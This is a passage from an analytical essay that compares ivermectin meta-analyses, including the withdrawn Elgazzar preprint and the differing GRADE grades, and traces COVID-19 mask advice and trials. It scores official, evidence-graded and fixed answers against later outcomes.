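For the severe patients in the Egyptian trial, the variance is 0.53. A Colombian trial by López-Medina and colleagues had 398 outpatients, and one patient died, in the placebo group. With the usual correction for a group without deaths, its variance is about 2.66. The Egyptian patients therefore get about five times the weight, although there were half as many. Methods that allow for real differences between trials narrow this gap but don't remove it.

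A tenfold reduction in deaths should have worried readers, since dexamethasone cut deaths by only about a third in the patients it helped most. In July 2021, Paul Garner, an editor at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, called the effect in some ivermectin studies "frankly not credible" in *Ivermectin treatment in humans for COVID-19*, a statement from the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine. By then, the Egyptian preprint had been public for eight months.

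### The Elgazzar preprint

Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, noticed that parts of the preprint seemed to come from other texts. He then opened the patient data that the researchers had put online. He and other investigators found patient records that looked like duplicates, and deaths dated before the trial was supposed to have started. Research Square, which hosted the preprint, withdrew it on 14 July 2021.

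The NIH panel had cited the preprint in January among the studies that reported fewer deaths, so it had not spotted the problem either. It still discounted the result because of its general criticisms of the trials.

Hill's team had included the Egyptian data too. Paul Sax of Harvard had invited Hill to submit the meta-analysis to the journal *Open Forum Infectious Diseases*. In a blog post for NEJM (2022), Sax recalls that Hill was repeatedly assured that the data were sound. The journal published the analysis on 6 July, eight days before Research Square acted. It later added an expression of concern and, according to its retraction notice, retracted the original once a corrected version was available.

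Hill and colleagues (2022) sorted the trials by quality in the corrected version of *Ivermectin for COVID-19*. The potentially fraudulent study had a relative risk of death of 0.08. When the researchers removed it and the other trials at high risk of bias, the pooled relative risk was 0.90 (interval 0.57 to 1.42). With only the trials at low risk of bias, it was 0.96 (interval 0.56 to 1.66), so almost all of the apparent benefit had disappeared. The intervals are too wide to prove that ivermectin fails, but these results give no reason to think that it works.

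GRADE has no category for invented data, and assessors mostly rely on the researchers' own account. Bryant and colleagues judged that the Egyptian trial had assigned its patients satisfactorily, and they had also written to its investigators and received data from them. Their result persisted when they removed the trials that looked biased, but that check does little to guard against a suspect trial that doesn't look biased.

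The Surgisphere paper on hydroxychloroquine had exposed the same weakness, but its evidence started at low certainty because it was an observational study. The Egyptian study was reported as a randomised trial, so its evidence started at high certainty.

### Two teams, two grades

Popp and colleagues published their Cochrane review on 28 July 2021, about six weeks after Bryant and colleagues published theirs. Both teams had searched for trials that spring and used GRADE. The table compares their grades for the evidence on deaths.

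| Step | Bryant and colleagues | Popp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the review | 24, with 3,406 people | 14, with 1,678 people |
| Trials used for deaths | 15, all pooled | 2 in hospital and 2 among outpatients, kept apart |
| Relative risk of death | 0.38 (0.19 to 0.73) | 0.60 (0.14 to 2.51) in hospital, 0.33 (0.01 to 8.05) among outpatients |
| Deduction for risk of bias | One level | One level |
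| Deduction for imprecision | None | Two levels |
| Certainty grade | Moderate | Very low |

The teams downgraded the evidence equally for risk of bias. Their grades differ only because they rated imprecision differently, which follows from the trials they chose to include before grading began.

Popp and colleagues left out most of the trials behind Bryant's estimate and gave a reason for each:

- Two trials combined ivermectin with the antibiotic doxycycline, so the effect could have come from either drug.
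- The Egyptian trial compared ivermectin with hydroxychloroquine, which the team did not accept as a fair comparison because it is ineffective and can cause harm.
- In two Iranian trials, about 30% and 75% of the patients had tested negative for the virus.
- Two trials counted deaths over the wrong period, one of them after about three months.
- One trial had no published results beyond a press release, and another did not report deaths in its journal article.

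Four of Bryant's 15 trials remained. In the two that covered outpatients, a single person had died. No grader could call that precise.

Bryant and colleagues also had an argument for not lowering the certainty grade. They used trial sequential analysis, which estimates how many patients a meta-analysis needs before its result is reliable. They needed 1,810 patients by this estimate and had 2,438. But they had calculated the requirement for a 62% reduction in deaths, the effect their own data showed. If that effect was exaggerated, the requirement was too low. Detecting a 20% reduction, with the same death rate in the comparison group, would take about 11,000 patients, even before allowing for differences between trials. Popp and colleagues add that the method can't correct for biased trials or unsuitable comparisons.

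Some of the exclusions are open to argument. Cochrane's team excluded the Egyptian trial because it compared ivermectin with hydroxychloroquine, a reason unrelated to the trial's real fault. Hydroxychloroquine made little difference to deaths in RECOVERY, so using it as the comparison could not have produced a tenfold gap. If the trial had used a placebo, its results might well have entered Cochrane's analysis, at least until Research Square withdrew the preprint.

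*Reconsidering Ivermectin*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that Popp and colleagues included so few studies that ivermectin had almost no chance of showing a statistically significant result. That is largely true, and a "very low" grade is the right response because it means the data can't settle the question. The objection would be strong against anyone who cited the review as proof that the drug fails, but the reviewers themselves wrote that they were "uncertain".

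The grades are not entirely consistent even within the Cochrane review. One outpatient result, on whether the virus had cleared after seven days, came from 24 people and had a relative risk of 3.00, with an interval from 0.13 to 67.06. The reviewers rated it low, one level above the evidence on deaths from 422 people, because the small trial had no faults in its conduct. Under the test's rules, a low grade means a q of 0.65, which is absurd for a result this imprecise.

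Other reviewers graded the evidence differently. The WHO's team pooled seven trials with 1,419 patients and found an odds ratio for death of 0.19, but still rated the certainty of the evidence very low. *Ivermectin under scrutiny*, which covers peer-reviewed trials up to February 2022, found low-certainty evidence that ivermectin might reduce deaths. It also found that trials at higher risk of bias were more likely to favour the drug.

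An examiner could prefer one team for its methods or its independence. Popp and colleagues link the Bryant and Kory reviews to two groups that campaigned for ivermectin, and state that nobody on their own team had ties to either side. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* reports that the Kory review fully met only eight of the 27 items on a standard reporting checklist for systematic reviews. The Bryant review is harder to dismiss in this way. It had a protocol, used GRADE and explained its deductions, so an examiner in June 2021 who wanted a grade from a peer-reviewed journal would have had a respectable reason to use it.

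### What the larger trials found

Most of the early trials were too small to show whether ivermectin keeps outpatients out of hospital. The Medical Letter summarises three later trials that came closer to answering it.

| Trial | People | Main outcome | Ivermectin | Comparison | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOGETHER (Brazil) | 1,358 | Hospital admission, or over six hours in an emergency department | 14.7% | 16.3% | 0.90 (0.70 to 1.16) |
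| IVERCOR-COVID19 (Argentina) | 501 | Hospital admission | 5.6% | 8.4% | 0.65 (0.32 to 1.31) |
| I-TECH (Malaysia) | 490 | Need for extra oxygen | 21.6% | 17.3% | 1.25 (0.87 to 1.80) |

TOGETHER, a platform trial, enrolled patients who had at least one risk factor for serious illness and had been ill for a week or less. They took 400 micrograms of ivermectin per kilogram of body weight, or a placebo, once a day for three days. The favourable end of the trial's interval is a 30% reduction, so TOGETHER alone does not rule out a useful effect.

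Two US trials reduced the remaining uncertainty about ivermectin. ACTIV-6 gave the same dose or a placebo to 1,591 outpatients. Ten people on ivermectin went into hospital or died, compared with nine on placebo, and the median recovery time was 12 days with ivermectin and 13 with placebo. Supporters argued that the dose was too low. In a second comparison, the investigators gave 600 micrograms per kilogram for six days, and the median recovery time was 11 days in both groups. COVID-OUT tested ivermectin in adults who were overweight or obese. The odds ratio for low blood oxygen, an emergency visit, hospital admission or death was 1.05 (interval 0.76 to 1.45).

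The British PRINCIPLE trial found a small benefit. Its patients reported recovering about two days sooner on ivermectin than under usual care, with a hazard ratio for recovery of 1.15 (interval 1.07 to 1.23; above 1 means faster recovery). Patients knew what they were taking, as they did in the trial's hydroxychloroquine test, and this weakens the result. The investigators had decided beforehand that a ratio below 1.2 would be too small to matter, and they estimated about a 19% chance that the true ratio was at least 1.2. The odds ratio for hospital admission or death was 1.02 (interval 0.63 to 1.62).

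When Cochrane's reviewers updated their ivermectin review in 2022, they narrowed it to studies registered before the trials began, which gives some protection against invented or rewritten studies. Eleven trials qualified. LSTM's *Ivermectin for COVID-19 review update* reports that the reviewers were more confident than before that ivermectin makes little or no difference, but their confidence was still low for many outcomes.

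Published opinion also moved against ivermectin. *Ivermectin repurposing for COVID-19*, a 2025 survey of the literature, found that the number of publications rejecting the drug rose from 16 to 119, while the number in favour fell. Some US states, including Arkansas and Idaho, went the other way in 2025 and passed laws allowing people to buy ivermectin without a prescription, but those laws have no bearing on whether it works.

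### The scores, with each team's grade

The claim is that ivermectin prevents hospitalisation or death among outpatients. The later outcome, y, is 0 because the large trials found no clearly meaningful reduction. The US body is the NIH panel.

| Date | WHO | NIH panel | q with Bryant's grade | q with Popp's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2020 | No position | No position | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 May 2020 | No position | No position | 0.50 | 0.50 |
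| 15 July 2020 | No position | No position | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 31 December 2020 | No position | Against | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 15 February 2021 | No position | No position | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 31 December 2021 | Against | No position | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Before the autumn of 2020, the evidence for ivermectin came mainly from cell-culture and non-randomised studies, so q is 0.50 for every grader. On those three dates, the official-position, evidence-graded and always-unsure answers each score 1 for consensus, 1.00 for certainty and 0.75 on outcome. The always-yes and always-no answers each score 0 for consensus and 0.84 for certainty, but on outcome always-yes scores 0.19 and always-no scores 0.99.

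Neither review existed before June 2021, so the entries for December 2020 and February 2021 apply each team's approach to the trials available by those dates. This seems fair to Bryant and colleagues, who argued that the evidence may have been sufficient before the end of 2020. With Popp's grade, q is 0.50 rather than 0.55 because the outpatient data favoured neither ivermectin nor placebo. One person died in the placebo group, and one went onto a ventilator in the ivermectin group.

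Each cell in the next two tables lists the consensus-matched, certainty-graded and outcome scores, in that order. The first table uses Bryant's grade, so the evidence-graded answer is 0.80.

| Answer | 31 December 2020 and 31 December 2021 | 15 February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Official-position | 0.5 / 0.71 / 0.87 | 1 / 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Evidence-graded | 0 / 1.00 / 0.36 | 0 / 1.00 / 0.36 |
| Always-yes | 0 / 0.99 / 0.19 | 0 / 0.99 / 0.19 |
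| Always-no | 0.5 / 0.51 / 0.99 | 0 / 0.51 / 0.99 |
| Always-unsure | 0.5 / 0.91 / 0.75 | 1 / 0.91 / 0.75 |

With Popp's grade, the evidence-graded answer is 0.50.

| Answer | 31 December 2020 and 31 December 2021 | 15 February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Official-position | 0.5 / 0.92 / 0.87 | 1 / 1.00 / 0.75 |
| Evidence-graded | 0.5 / 1.00 / 0.75 | 1 / 1.00 / 0.75 |
| Always-yes | 0 / 0.84 / 0.19 | 0 / 0.84 / 0.19 |
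| Always-no | 0.5 / 0.84 / 0.99 | 0 / 0.84 / 0.99 |
| Always-unsure | 0.5 / 1.00 / 0.75 | 1 / 1.00 / 0.75 |

With Bryant's grade, certainty-graded scoring almost exactly reverses the ranking that the outcome supports. A confident "yes" scores 0.99, and a confident "no" scores 0.51. With Popp's grade, the two confident answers tie at 0.84, and admitting uncertainty scores highest. The answers and their date are the same in both cases, so the scores differ only because of which review the examiner chose.

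Averaging the two values of q gives 0.65, the value for low certainty. Always-unsure then scores 0.98 and always-yes 0.94, which is a more sensible order. But averaging still gives half the weight to an estimate that relied on suspect data, and by the end of 2021 it was widely known that Research Square had withdrawn the Egyptian trial. A conscientious examiner would have stopped using Bryant's grade for the final date, although the scoring rules don't require this.

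The disagreement almost disappears if the claim is read as being about hospital admission alone. Bryant's moderate grade was for deaths, mostly among hospital patients. For hospital admission, the same team had two trials with 194 people and rated the evidence very low. An examiner who used that grade would set q at 0.55. The claim covers both admission and death, so the rules allow an examiner to use either grade.

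Both recommendations against ivermectin allowed its use in clinical trials. If they are counted as taking no position, the official-position answer becomes 0.5 on all six dates. The answer's certainty-graded score on the two December dates rises from 0.71 to 0.91 with Bryant's grade, and from 0.92 to 1.00 with Popp's. Its outcome score falls from 0.87 to 0.75, because counting the recommendations as advice against ivermectin gave an answer closer to the truth.

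### Why official advice beat the trial count

Bryant and colleagues argued that if one randomised trial was enough to adopt dexamethasone, two dozen were more than enough for ivermectin. But that one trial, RECOVERY, had 6,425 patients in its dexamethasone comparison, of whom 1,592 died. The 15 ivermectin trials with data on deaths had 2,438 patients in total, and far fewer deaths. The official-position answer scores better on outcome than the answer based on Bryant's grade on all three later dates, with 0.87 against 0.36 on two of them and 0.75 against 0.36 on the third.

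This success was partly due to careful reading. The NIH panel criticized the trials for small samples, mixed treatments and unclear outcomes. Assessors using GRADE are supposed to look for faults of this sort, and an examiner who took them seriously would not have chosen a moderate grade. Sax was similarly careful in January 2021. He thought the ivermectin trials looked stronger than those for hydroxychloroquine ever had, but he still supported the panel's advice against the drug until larger trials reported.

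It also comes partly from a habit of rejecting unproven drugs. Most old drugs that researchers try against a new disease probably fail, so a sceptic will usually be right before seeing any data. Certainty-graded scoring, as set up here, gives no credit for this because it starts every claim at 0.5 and changes the score only when studies appear. An examiner who started ivermectin at 0.1 would have needed much better trials to reach 0.8. In May 2020, the same starting point would have made steroids seem unlikely to work.

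## Public masking: advice reversed while the evidence stayed weak

Between March and June 2020, the CDC and the WHO both went from advising healthy people against masks to advising them to wear one, before there were results from any trial of masks against COVID-19. Officials who doubted ivermectin, by contrast, waited for larger trials, and the results supported their doubts. Researchers still disagree about whether the new mask advice lowered infections.

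Part of the disagreement arises because the question "Do masks work?" combines several claims. A mask may protect the wearer, and it may also protect other people by catching the droplets that an infected wearer breathes out, which researchers call source control. The type of mask also matters. A respirator such as an N95 seals against the face and must filter at least 95% of very fine test particles, while a surgical mask fits loosely. Cloth varies widely, with filtration ranging from 0.7% to 60% in tests cited by the WHO.

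Wearing a mask is also different from being advised or ordered to wear one. The claim in this test is that advising the public to wear masks lowers infections among wearers and the people around them.

### How the advice changed

WHO's *Rational use of personal protective equipment for coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020), dated 27 February, advised people without symptoms not to wear a mask of any type. WHO's reasons were unnecessary cost, pressure on supplies and a "false sense of security" that might lead people to neglect other precautions. Medical masks were in short supply worldwide, and panic buying was making the shortage worse. These concerns were sensible, but they are not evidence that masks fail to stop infections. WHO kept the same position in its 19 March guidance, *Advice on the use of masks in the community* (2020).

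In the United States, the CDC had recommended masks for health workers and people with symptoms, according to Live Science's *Everyone should wear face 'masks' in public, CDC now recommends*. On 3 April it recommended cloth face coverings for everyone in places where people have trouble keeping their distance, such as grocery stores. CDC's *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* bases this advice on new studies, which had found that people without symptoms could spread the virus. If anyone might be infectious, source control requires everyone to cover their faces, not just people with a cough.

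The CDC based its new advice on evidence about how the virus spreads. It listed seven recent studies, none of which tested masks. Surgeon General Jerome Adams defended the earlier advice by saying that the best evidence at the time had not suggested that masks protect healthy wearers, Courthouse News reported. The new advice did not contradict this, because its purpose was to protect other people.

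Supply still determined which type of mask the CDC recommended. The agency wanted surgical masks and N95s kept for health workers, and described both as in short supply in its questions and answers of 4 April 2020. It therefore recommended cloth masks, the type with the least evidence behind it.

The WHO's new guidance of 6 April still did not recommend masks for healthy people in the community. Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, write that the WHO cited the lack of randomised trials in the community and, again, the danger of a false sense of security. For the next two months the two bodies gave opposite advice on nearly the same evidence.

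On 5 June the WHO changed its position and advised governments to encourage the public to wear masks in certain settings where the virus was spreading (*Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19*, 2020). It acknowledged in the same document that widespread masking "is not yet supported by high quality or direct scientific evidence". The WHO based the change on studies of spread by people without symptoms, observational studies of masks, people's values and preferences, and the difficulty of keeping a distance. Its list of likely advantages also included giving people a feeling that they could help, income for those who sew masks, and cultural expression, which may be real benefits but have no bearing on whether masks lower infections.

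The advice then became firmer. WHO's *Mask use in the context of COVID-19* (2020), dated 1 December, recommended masks in shops, shared workplaces and schools, and indoors at any distance unless the ventilation was known to be adequate. WHO called the evidence that masks protect healthy people in the community "limited and inconsistent". ECDC, the European Union's agency for disease control, also recommended masks in confined public spaces while describing the evidence for medical masks in the community as limited.

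The CDC changed its advice twice more in 2021. On 13 May it told fully vaccinated people they could go without masks in most places, because the vaccines protected them well and seemed to reduce spread. On 27 July it asked them to wear masks indoors again in areas with substantial or high transmission, because the Delta variant was spreading and vaccinated people who caught it could pass it on. Between those dates, the risk that a vaccinated person would infect someone had changed, but the evidence about masks had not.

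### The review behind the June advice

At the start of June 2020, Chu, Akl and colleagues published *Physical distancing, face masks, and eye protection to prevent person-to-person transmission*, a systematic review commissioned by the WHO. They found no randomised trials of masks against COVID-19, SARS or MERS. Their main estimate came from ten observational studies with 2,647 people, which had adjusted for at least some differences between people who wore masks and people who did not. The odds ratio for infection was 0.15 (interval 0.07 to 0.34). They estimated that about 3% of exposed people who wore a mask became infected, compared with 17% of those who did not.

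Most of these studies took place in hospitals, and many of the masks were respirators. For other masks, the odds ratio was 0.33 (interval 0.17 to 0.61). Outside health care, an unadjusted comparison gave a relative risk of 0.56 (interval 0.40 to 0.79), mostly from households and contacts of known cases. The Danish trial's investigators later noted that none of the three studies outside health care was about COVID-19. The cotton masks in the review had 12 to 16 layers, far more than most homemade masks.

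Chu and colleagues rated the certainty low, but they explained in a footnote to their table that they were highly certain that masks reduce infection and had low certainty only about the size of the reduction. This makes the grade harder to use for a claim about direction, such as "wearing a mask near an infected person lowers the risk", because q would be 0.95 based on the footnote but 0.65 based on the grade. The senior author, Holger Schünemann, was also the first author of the GRADE handbook, so inexperience with the system can't explain the discrepancy.

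Neither number applies directly to advice for the public. People in a supermarket usually spend less time near an infected person than a nurse or spouse does, and they can ignore the advice. An assessor should lower the certainty rating by at least one level for indirectness.

### The Danish trial

DANMASK-19 was the first randomised trial of masks against COVID-19 to report results, in November 2020. In *Effectiveness of Adding a Mask Recommendation to Other Public Health Measures*, Bundgaard and colleagues randomised 6,024 adults who spent more than three hours a day outside the home. Half received 50 surgical masks and a recommendation to wear one whenever they were out among other people, and the others received no such recommendation. After a month, 42 people in the mask group had become infected (1.8%), against 53 in the comparison group (2.1%). The odds ratio was 0.82, with a confidence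 interval from 0.54 to 1.23.

The investigators designed the trial to detect a halving of infections, from 2% to 1%. The result makes an effect that large unlikely but is compatible with a smaller useful effect or none. Only 46% of the mask group reported wearing the masks as instructed, and another 47% mostly did so. Those who followed the instructions exactly did no better, with an odds ratio of 0.93, which suggests that poor adherence doesn't explain the weak effect, but the interval is very wide, from 0.56 to 1.54.

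False positives may have hidden part of an effect. Bundgaard and colleagues report that in an earlier check, the antibody test was correctly negative for 99.5% of uninfected people. With roughly 2,400 people in each group, up to about 12 uninfected people per group might have tested positive. Removing 12 cases from both groups would lower the odds ratio from 0.82 to about 0.75, which is still far from conclusive.

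The trial could not measure source control. Fewer than 5% of people in Denmark wore masks at the time, so participants spent the month among people without masks, and nobody tested the people whom the participants might have infected. The investigators warned readers not to conclude that masks for everyone would be ineffective. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that the editors of the journal that published the trial took it to show that masks probably protect wearers less than they protect others. That conclusion also went beyond the data, because the trial measured only protection of wearers and couldn't show which effect is larger.

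### The Bangladesh village trial

Abaluck and colleagues randomised whole villages, so their trial could capture both kinds of protection. It covered 342,183 adults in 600 villages. In half of the villages, households received free masks, local leaders wore them, and promoters stopped people in public to remind them. Mask-wearing was 13.3% in the comparison villages and 42.3% in the mask villages. Staff took blood from people who reported symptoms and agreed to a test, about 40% of those with symptoms. The main outcome, having both symptoms and antibodies, occurred in 0.76% of people in the comparison villages and 0.68% in the mask villages. The adjusted ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.82 to 1.00).

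The ratio was 0.89 (interval 0.78 to 1.00) in villages that received surgical masks and 0.94 (interval 0.78 to 1.10) in villages that received cloth masks. Among people aged 60 or over, surgical masks were associated with a 35% reduction. But the age pattern is not robust, because the ratio for cloth masks in this age group changes from 1.08 to 0.79 depending on how the analysis treats people who refused the blood test.

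Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2022), in *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial*, counted the cases behind the percentages and found 1,086 in the mask villages and 1,106 in the comparison villages. The rates differ mainly because staff had enrolled 170,497 people in the mask villages and 156,938 in the others. The staff who sought consent knew which villages would get masks, and they recorded households as absent 1.4 times as often in the comparison villages. If the extra people in the mask villages were unusually healthy or less inclined to report symptoms, the rate there would have been lower even if masks had no effect.

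This bias could explain the whole difference only if the 13,559 extra people had produced no cases, which is hard to believe. But it could explain some of the difference, and chance could explain the rest. Chikina and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on the main outcome when they compared the paired villages with a simpler test.

The trial also tested something slightly different from the claim about advice. Bangladesh's government had recommended masks since April 2020 and required them since late May, so people in the comparison villages had already received the advice, and about 13% of them wore a mask. Abaluck and colleagues measured the effect of adding free masks and personal reminders. The 13% figure suggests that advice, even with the threat of a fine, did little to increase mask-wearing in rural Bangladesh.

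### Later reviews and trials

In January 2023 Cochrane updated its review *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (Jefferson, Dooley et al., 2023). The review found that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference" to laboratory-confirmed influenza or COVID-19, as quoted in *Association between face mask use and risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection*. The pooled relative risk was 1.01, but the confidence interval ran from 0.72 to 1.42, which includes a risk reduction of more than a quarter. The reviewers also warned that the true effect might differ from their estimate.

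Many commentators took the review as proof that masks do not work. In March 2023 Karla Soares-Weiser, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, called that reading inaccurate and misleading. She said the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of respiratory viruses, and that the results were inconclusive. "Inconclusive" describes the interval more fairly than "probably makes little or no difference", which is GRADE's standard wording for moderate certainty.

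Reviewers who include other kinds of evidence tend to judge masks more favourably. In *Effectiveness of face masks for reducing transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, Boulos, Curran and colleagues (2023) included observational studies and concluded that masks generally reduced transmission, although most of those studies had serious flaws.

A 2024 Norwegian trial favoured masks, but on self-reported symptoms rather than confirmed infections. It asked 4,647 adults to wear a surgical mask in public places for two weeks or to go without. In the mask group, 8.9% reported respiratory symptoms, compared with 12.2% of the others, an odds ratio of 0.71 (interval 0.58 to 0.87). Participants knew which group they were in, and the trial had too few confirmed COVID-19 cases to show an effect on them. Like the Danish trial, it measured only protection of the wearer.

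### Which evidence should count most?

People who put randomised trials first can point out that observational studies estimated much larger benefits from masks than the trials did. Chu and colleagues' pooled figure means 85% lower odds of infection. The Brazilian study *Social Distancing, Mask Use, and Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* found a reduction of 87% for people who wore masks when out, and the WHO's December guidance cites studies from Beijing and Thailand that found reductions of 79% and 77%. The Danish and Bangladeshi trials found reductions of 18% and 9%. Confounding would produce such a gap, since people who always wear a mask probably also avoid crowded bars, and observational studies had also made hydroxychloroquine look effective.

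*Reevaluating Mask Effectiveness* makes a similar argument and notes that drug regulators trust observational studies only when the effects are very large. In *Mask mandates in light of DANMASK-19*, Matthews (2021) complains of a double standard in which leading US scientists insisted on trials before anyone used hydroxychloroquine, but public bodies recommended masks without trials.

The opposing argument is that the trials didn't measure how well masks work when people wear them. A drug trial can make sure that most patients take the drug, but a mask trial usually tests a recommendation, and the measured effect shrinks as more participants ignore it. Participants also catch the virus during meals and at home, when hardly anyone wears a mask. A trial that randomises individuals doesn't measure source control, the protection a mask gives people around the wearer, as *Quantifying the preventive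 effect of wearing face masks* explains for the Danish trial. *COVID-19 false dichotomies and a comprehensive review of the evidence* adds that many researchers would consider it unethical to ask a comparison group to go without masks in a pandemic. Laboratory studies avoid these problems and find that masks block droplets and particles, but they can't show how many infections that prevents.

Adjusting the Bangladesh result for how many people wore masks narrows the gap between the trials and the observational studies. If the infection rate falls in proportion to the share of people wearing masks, a 9% fall when that share rises from 13.3% to 42.3% implies a fall of about 30% when everyone goes from no mask to a mask. The trial's confidence interval gives a range from zero to nearly 60%. These numbers are rough because infections in real epidemics don't fall proportionally. Even so, the Bangladesh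 result fits a moderate benefit from wearing masks, but not the 85% from the observational studies.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on which claim is being judged. Laboratory evidence is relevant to whether a well-fitting mask lowers the wearer's exposure, and a trial of mask advice is of little use there. The trials are more relevant to whether a government will lower infections by advising people to wear masks, because the effect of advice includes people who ignore it and infections caught at home. Nobody has run the trial that would settle this second question, which would give the advice to some communities and not others, and test everyone for infection.

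### Is weak evidence a reason to wait?

In April 2020 Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* that governments should encourage masks without waiting for better evidence. They wrote that a lack of trials did not mean that masks failed. The disease was spreading fast and killing people, masks were cheap, and people could make their own without taking any from hospitals. Even a small effect might matter because it compounds. If masks prevented 5% of infections at each round of transmission, the tenth round would have about 40% fewer cases.

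Graham Martin, Esmée Hanna and Robert Dingwall replied in the same journal that precaution applies to interventions as well as to diseases. Nobody had measured the harms of masking whole populations, so those harms could not be assumed to be zero. People might take more risks or find the masks distressing, and small harms to each person can add up to a lot of damage when a policy affects everyone every day. The WHO's list of possible harms in June 2020 included skin problems, difficulty for deaf people who rely on lip-reading, and the false sense of security that its earlier guidance had warned about.

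Let q be the chance that the advice works, B its benefit if it does, and C the harms and other drawbacks of giving it. Advising masks is worthwhile if q × B is greater than C. If q is 0.5, the advice is worth giving when C is a tenth of B but not when C is six-tenths of B. A correct certainty grade gives q but not B or C. Greenhalgh and colleagues, who recommended masks, and their critics, who advised caution, could therefore accept each other's view of the evidence without changing their advice.

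Later findings from Bangladesh count against the worry in C that masks would give people a false sense of security. With mask promotion, the share of people keeping their distance rose from 24.1% to 29.2%, and public places were no more crowded. People in other countries might behave differently.

Hydroxychloroquine exposes a weakness in the precaution argument. In March 2020 it was also cheap and familiar, and it might have helped. Much the same reasoning would have supported giving it to everyone in hospital, and the FDA's authorisation came close to doing so. The better reply to Matthews is that the potential harms differed, since hydroxychloroquine could disturb the heart's rhythm, while a cloth mask is mostly a nuisance. But a low risk of harm justifies only wearing masks, not claiming that they work, and their effect still has to be studied. In June 2020 the WHO asked countries that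 adopted masks to study the results properly, and very few ran a trial.

### Positions and scores at the six dates

The US body for this claim is the CDC.

| Date | WHO | CDC | Evidence on the claim | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2020 | Against | Against | Weak and conflicting | 0.50 |
| 15 May 2020 | Against | For | Weak and conflicting | 0.50 |
| 15 July 2020 | For | For | Very low, in favour | 0.55 |
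| 31 December 2020 | For | For | Weak and conflicting | 0.50 |
| 15 February 2021 | For | For | Weak and conflicting | 0.50 |
| 31 December 2021 | For | For | Low, in favour | 0.65 |

The July grade starts from the "low" rating given by Chu and colleagues and drops one level for indirectness. The final grade starts at high because the Bangladesh trial was public by then. It loses one level because staff and villagers knew who was getting masks and another because the confidence interval reaches 1. A further deduction for testing mask promotion rather than advice would lower q to 0.55.

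The entry for December 2020 is the most debatable. The WHO's guidance that month cites a review of nine trials, mostly of influenza-like illness in the community. The review found that masks may make little or no difference to laboratory-confirmed illness (relative risk 0.91, interval 0.66 to 1.26) and rated this finding as moderate certainty. An examiner who relied on that grade would set q at 0.20, while one who relied on Chu and colleagues' published grade would set it at 0.65. With q at 0.20, always-yes would score 0.51 and always-no 0.99. With q at 0.65, they would score 0.94 and 0.70. As with ivermectin, the examiner's choice of review would decide which confident answer scores higher. The table uses 0.50 because the two bodies of evidence point in opposite directions and both are indirect.

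Each cell in the next table gives the consensus-matched score and then the certainty-graded score.

| Answer | 31 March 2020 | 15 May 2020 | 15 July 2020 | 31 December 2020 and 15 February 2021 | 31 December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official-position | 1 / 0.84 | 0.5 / 0.84 | 1 / 0.88 | 1 / 0.84 | 1 / 0.94 |
| Evidence-graded | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 | 1 / 1.00 |
| Always-yes | 0 / 0.84 | 0.5 / 0.84 | 1 / 0.88 | 1 / 0.84 | 1 / 0.94 |
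| Always-no | 1 / 0.84 | 0.5 / 0.84 | 0 / 0.80 | 0 / 0.84 | 0 / 0.70 |
| Always-unsure | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 0.98 |

Between March and July 2020, the consensus-matched score of a flat "no" falls from 1 to 0, and that of a flat "yes" rises from 0 to 1. The evidence on the claim barely changed in those months, and q rises by only 0.05. The advice changed because of knowledge about how the virus spreads and the idea of using cloth masks to get around the shortage.

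Consensus-matched scoring also penalises people who agree with the WHO about the evidence. In December 2020, a respondent could have repeated the WHO's description of the evidence, "limited and inconsistent", and given a probability of 0.5. That counts as "unsure", which doesn't match the advice to wear masks, so it scores 0. If the respondent had added "but wear one, because there is little downside", an examiner who scored the advice would have given full marks, as with "hold off" in the steroid example.

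### Scoring a claim that nobody has settled

The outcome score requires a value for y, but we can't safely assign one here. The table therefore gives the score if the claim is true, false, or unresolved. In the last column, we assume the claim has an even chance of being true, so the score is the average of the other two.

| Answer and date | Claim true | Claim false | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
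| Official-position, 31 March 2020 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Official-position, 15 May 2020 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Official-position, four later dates | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Evidence-graded, 15 July 2020 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Evidence-graded, 31 December 2021 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Evidence-graded, other four dates | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always-yes, all dates | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Always-no, all dates | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
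| Always-unsure, all dates | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the claim is true, officials were wrong in March 2020 and right from June onwards; if it is false, the reverse holds. Over the six dates, the official-position answer averages 0.79 if the claim is true, against 0.78 for the evidence-graded answer. If the claim is false, it averages 0.39, against 0.71. The official-position answer scores about the same as the evidence-graded answer in the first case and much lower in the second, mainly because it is so confident.

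The "unresolved" column favours admitting uncertainty only because it gives the claim an even chance of being true, which guarantees that an answer of 0.5 scores best. That even chance reflects a present-day judgement of the evidence, the same kind of judgement that certainty-graded scoring already uses, so the column can't serve as an independent check on that scoring. The two schemes should be compared with the claim treated as true, with it treated as false, and with masks left out.

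A narrower claim would avoid some of this trouble. "Recommending surgical masks halves the wearer's risk of infection" has a reasonably clear answer, because the largest reduction within the Danish interval is 46%. So y is probably 0, at least where few other people wear masks, and a confident "yes" scores 0.19. "Lowers infections" is much harder to settle, because a reduction of a few per cent might still matter to a whole country, but only a very large trial could detect it.

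## How far official guidance disagreed and how fast it changed

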